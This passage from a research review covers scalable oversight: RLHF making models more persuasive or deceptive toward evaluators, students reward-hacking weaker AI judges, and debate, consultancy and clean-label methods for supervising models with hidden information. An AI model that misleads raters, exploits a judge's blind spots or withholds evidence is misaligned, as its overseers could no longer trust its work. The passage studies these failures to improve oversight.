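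Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of this to faults in the training setup. Their longer post on the subject explains that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000, so the model usually couldn't have found the right answer. The reward models weren't given any of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward, the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat, and the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. When they switched to a model that could read longer texts, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both it and the reward model, reward and accuracy rose together.

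Wen and colleagues replied that many developers truncate texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. A reward model without the passage is a less-informed supervisor. But the student couldn't read most of the passage either, so the question experiments show that training makes a student more persuasive when neither side can check the truth, not that the student hides an answer it could have found.

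The rerun isn't conclusive either. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the missing-text fault into their own version, accuracy dropped, but reward and accuracy still didn't move in opposite directions, so the choice of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. They covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human judges. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly the original experiment shows it.

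Work from 2025 found a similar effect but shows that it depends on the task. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often a small Llama model made deceptively positive claims before and after RLHF. The rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the model had information that the truth was negative, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it had no information about the truth. The increase was larger when the model didn't know the answer, which is closer to bluffing than to concealing a known fact.

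*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that includes human feedback. Deception fell by as much as 70% in a conversation about nutrition and 24% in one about charity, where the speakers' aims were compatible. In a conversation about housing, where misleading the other side could help the model succeed, deception rose by 32% for a smaller Llama model and by 235% for a larger one. So feedback can teach honesty when honesty also helps with the task. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the evaluators could see, so other parts of instruction tuning may explain some of the change.

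The cleanest recent comparison is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics and changed only the source of reward. In one version, a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and judged whether the final answer was correct. In another, a program compared the answer with a reference answer that the student never saw. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The student's accuracy began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

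When the weaker judge gave the rewards, the student's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less and less related to whether the answers were correct. This happened faster with a still weaker judge. When the program with the reference answers gave the rewards, the student reached 77.3% accuracy. The judge read the same problems as the student, so it lacked ability rather than inputs. Even so, the effect was the one Lang and colleagues predict for a supervisor that lacks inputs.

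The judge's scores showed only steady improvement, so finding the peak would have required correct answers, as in the weak-to-strong experiments. Rewards based on reference answers had a milder drawback. The gap between the student's rewards on training problems and on new ones was larger than with the judge, so even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that what the student learns will carry over to new problems.

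## Giving the supervisor some of the missing information

In the hospital, the supervisor can't give the student its extra information when a new film arrives. In oversight, the student has the missing information and can share some of it while the supervisor judges its work. For example, it could show the rater the discarded error message. But the student chooses what to show, and it gets more reward when its work looks good.

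Suppose that in the running example the supervisor sees only X, but the student can tell it what Z is. If the supervisor can't check this, a student that wants a high rating for work with X = 1 will always say that Z is 0, so its report carries no information. If the student can prove what Z is, it will do so when Z is 0 and stay silent when Z is 1. A supervisor who knows the student could have proved Z's value can then take silence as a sign that Z is 1. But real supervisors often don't know what the student could have shown them. One way around this is to add a second party that also sees Z and gains by exposing the student.

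### Debate and consultancy

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. Each tries to win the judge's verdict, so each gains by exposing the other's false claims. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also requires evidence the debaters can't fake. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

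In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a procedure for a judge who can't see what the debaters see. The judge answers questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters can read.

1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, one of them correct, and gives each a probability.
2. Each debater gets one of the answers to defend. Both write opening statements of up to 750 characters without seeing each other's. Up to 250 of those characters can be quotations, which the software certifies as word for word.
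3. The judge comments, asks questions, revises the probabilities and decides whether to continue.
4. If the debate continues, the debaters reply in turn and the judge repeats step 3.
5. At the end, the judge scores the logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Each debater scores the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer.

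The penalty matters because in an endless debate the debaters could reveal the whole story, and there would be no gap left to study.

In consultancy, the judge talks to a single expert, who gets twice as much space as a debater. The expert has to defend the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, and the judge doesn't know which. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a system tries to convince someone who can't tell true answers from false ones.

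### Experiments with hidden inputs

The earliest test used images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues wanted to study debaters that think better than the judge, but most AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people, so they gave the debaters more information instead. The judge was a network trained to recognize a digit from 6 of its bright pixels, chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other named a false one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal, without being able to lie about them, until the judge had seen 6. The judge then picked the digit that fitted the pixels better. The honest player won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could use whichever false digit worked best. With 4 pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest player won 85.2% of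 the time.

Part of this improvement comes from narrowing ten possible digits to two. In a harder version, the liar named no digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong one. The honest player then won 74.4% of the time with 6 pixels and 59.7% with 4. These figures are fairer to compare with the judge's accuracy on random pixels. Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not show a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

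For the reading task, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from a university debate team, to act as debaters, consultants and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the average story. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were right about equally often in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%), partly because GPT-4 quoted little of the story and argued poorly for wrong answers.

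In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit from AI debaters. The researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive.

| Experiment | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge with the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts and judges | About 50% | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
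| Khan and colleagues, AI experts and human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, AI experts and AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) also found that the judge was more accurate when the debating instructions were more persuasive, though that run used only ten training questions.

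Much of the benefit seems to come from the quotations. When Khan and colleagues varied what an AI judge could see, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. So in these experiments, debate helps largely by finding the right passage and showing it to the judge.

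Kenton and colleagues, in their 2024 study of weak judges, repeated the comparison on three tasks with a hidden article. Debate beat answering without the article for every judge except the weakest. But all the judges did best when they read the article themselves, so giving the supervisor the missing input, when that is possible, is better than giving it a debate about that input.

### Can hidden information stand in for ability?

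A verified quotation helps because the judge can read it just as well as the debaters can. Khan and colleagues note that their judges lacked only access to the text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out more generally that hiding information from a judge leaves the judge's reasoning abilities intact.

In an ability gap, the judge lacks those abilities. Suppose Z now follows from the log by a long calculation that the judge can't do, instead of being a fact outside the log. The debaters have no hidden text to quote, so they can only offer reasoning, and the judge may be no better at following it than at doing the calculation.

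Debate can still help if the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a step that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Say Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below 1,000,000, and also states how many of them are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

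Real judges also make mistakes when they check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider an organizer who reviews an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, an organizer who picks requirements at random needs 95 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict. With that many checks, an organizer who misjudges one in a hundred and rejects the schedule at the first apparent failure would accept a flawless schedule only 38% of the time. A critic who knows where the conflict is could reduce the work to a single check.

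Zhang and colleagues prove that a series of small checks can keep both kinds of error low when one large check with the same total effort can't, provided that splitting the work makes each check easy enough. Their worked example assumes the difficulty of each check, so we don't yet know how much easier splitting makes the work for real people. They also cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judgments varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

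Extra information can therefore substitute for extra ability when the student can produce a short piece of evidence that the supervisor can check, such as two talks booked into the same room. Such evidence may not exist for some arguments. Irving and colleagues describe a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. A debater may point to the exact lemma that fails, but the judge doesn't understand most of the words in it.

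### When the judge sees the same inputs

Standard weak-to-strong experiments, like those of Burns and colleagues, give both models the same text, so they test a gap in ability. Kenton and colleagues tested the same kind of gap in debate, using five sets of questions with no hidden article that covered general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. As a judge, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than when answering alone, while Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. The weakest judge did worse with debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges' training may have favored direct questions, since models rarely practice judging debates.

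Debate beat consultancy on these questions, and it also did so for every type of judge in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). But a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct for 84% of these questions. Judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

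*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when debate helps a judge who sees everything. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy, the critic, read the solution and either agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check.

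They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also examined transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the work itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
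| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. For example, a critic could name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's objection instead of checking it. The debater was the better problem solver in all five pairs, so a stronger model isn't enough to produce a gain.

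A single critique gave almost all of the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals in the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. The judge improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. But it was about as accurate as the critic, so it still missed most of what the critic missed. The gain for the first pair also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The experiment can't show whether one condition would be enough, because it had only five pairs and the two conditions always held or failed together.

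*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested people as well as models and again hid no text from the judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The 507 participants weren't experts, and about half started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Each participant answered before and after reading a debate or a consultancy.

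| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% (not significant) |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but they ended only about 8 points above guessing and 9 points ahead of the consultancy group. With about 100 people in each condition, the gap between the groups could be due to chance. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, so confidence was a useful guide. Discussing the debate in groups did not help. Although the experiment hid no text, the participants mostly lacked facts, and they could presumably follow a 100-word argument about aircraft. The result is therefore better evidence about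 missing knowledge than about arguments that are too hard to understand.

### Many cheap labels or a few correct ones

Relabeling a small sample with both views can supply information the supervisor lacks, as well as diagnose a student's errors, and it doesn't depend on the student's cooperation. These clean labels cost more than the supervisor's usual ones, so there is a tradeoff between quantity and quality. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) makes this tradeoff concrete by pricing a high-quality label at one unit and a weak model's label at a fraction of that, such as a tenth.

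We can apply these prices to a larger version of the running example. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common types of case, each with its own usual answer, and Z reverses that answer in a fifth of cases. A cheap supervisor knows the usual answers but doesn't see Z. A student sees both the type and Z, has a budget of 1,050 units, and guesses on types it has never seen.

| What the budget buys | Student's error rate |
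|---|---|
| 10,500 cheap labels | 20% |
| 1,050 correct labels | About 17% |
| 10,000 cheap labels and 50 correct ones | Close to 0% |

From the cheap labels, the student learns all the usual answers but nothing about Z. The 1,050 correct labels cover only about 65% of the types. In the mixture, the cheap labels supply the usual answers, and the 50 correct labels include about ten cases with Z = 1, all of which contradict the usual answer. A student that looks for simple corrections can learn from these cases to reverse the answer whenever Z is 1. The mixture works so well because the supervisor's mistakes follow one simple rule. If each type had its own exceptions, 50 correct labels would reveal very few of them.

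### How many clean labels are enough

Li and Cai calculate how many clean labels someone needs to choose between weak supervisors, or to mix them, when unlabeled data can't reveal the errors they share. Let s be the student trained on some mixture and f the truth. The student's squared error is

‖s − f‖² = ‖s‖² − 2⟨s, f⟩ + ‖f‖²

where ⟨s, f⟩ is the average of s times f. Unlabeled data are enough to compute the first term, and the last is the same for every mixture. Only the middle term requires clean labels. With m supervisors, every mixture is a weighted average of m students, so comparing mixtures requires at most m − 1 unknown numbers, one for each independent difference between those students. This holds even if the student has millions of features.

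With n clean labels, the expected excess error over the best mixture is at most v²(m − 1)/n, where v² is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input. Li and Cai also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Someone who knows the supervisors' exact training rules may need fewer labels, but people who use language models as supervisors rarely have such rules.

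In the earlier example with two supervisors and two possible worlds, a mixture with weight w produces the student (4w − 2)a + b, and the best value of 4w − 2 is 1/2 in the first world and −1/2 in the second. Someone who doesn't know that these are the only two possibilities can estimate the best value by multiplying each correct label by a and averaging the products. In the first world, each product is a(a/2 + c) = 1/2 + ac, which has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1. Setting 4w − 2 equal to the average of n products gives an expected excess error of 1/n. Equal weights give an excess of 0.25 without any labels, so using correct labels does better on average once there are more than four of them, and 100 labels reduce the expected excess to 0.01.

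Deciding whether to train a student or use the supervisor's answers directly takes more labels when the labels are noisier or when the student and supervisor are closer in accuracy. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the difference in error, so a difference a tenth as large requires about 100 times as many. In Li and Cai's simulations, making two independent decisions of this kind at once took about 175 labels, and making 256 took about 749. When all the decisions depended on the same unknown, about 100 labels were enough for any number of them.

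Li and Cai also ask when weak supervisors are worth using alongside clean labels. Let σ² be the noise in the clean labels, D the effective number of things the student must learn, and R the excess error of the best mixture. Weak supervisors stop being worthwhile at roughly

n ≈ σ²(D − (m − 1)) / R

With five supervisors, D = 500, σ² = 1 and R = 0.1, this gives about 5,000 clean labels. With fewer than that, it is better to use the clean labels to choose a mixture, and with more, it is better to train on the clean labels alone.

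Rare failures can make a random sample misleading. If the supervisor's blind spot covers one case in 1,000, 200 randomly chosen clean labels have an 82% chance of missing it. The bounds also assume squared error and a student whose predictions are a linear function of its training labels. Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data.

### When nobody can produce a correct label

Clean labels have to come from someone who gets the answer right when given all the information. A supervisor who lacks only inputs could plausibly do this once they have them. But a reviewer who can't understand a million lines of code already has all the inputs, and more labels from that reviewer will contain the same blind spots, however carefully they are made.

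People could still label the easier problems correctly, but such labels can't distinguish a truthful student from one that predicts what people would conclude, as in Christiano and colleagues' diamond example. Labels made with the help of debate may be more accurate than unaided ones, but measuring any improvement requires known answers. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles for this reason, and they treat the extension to tasks such as designing experiments as an untested hypothesis.

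Mathematics is a partial exception. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can confirm a proof that no person can follow. But as Zhang and colleagues note, the formal theorem may not match the original informal claim, so a person still has to understand both well enough to compare them.
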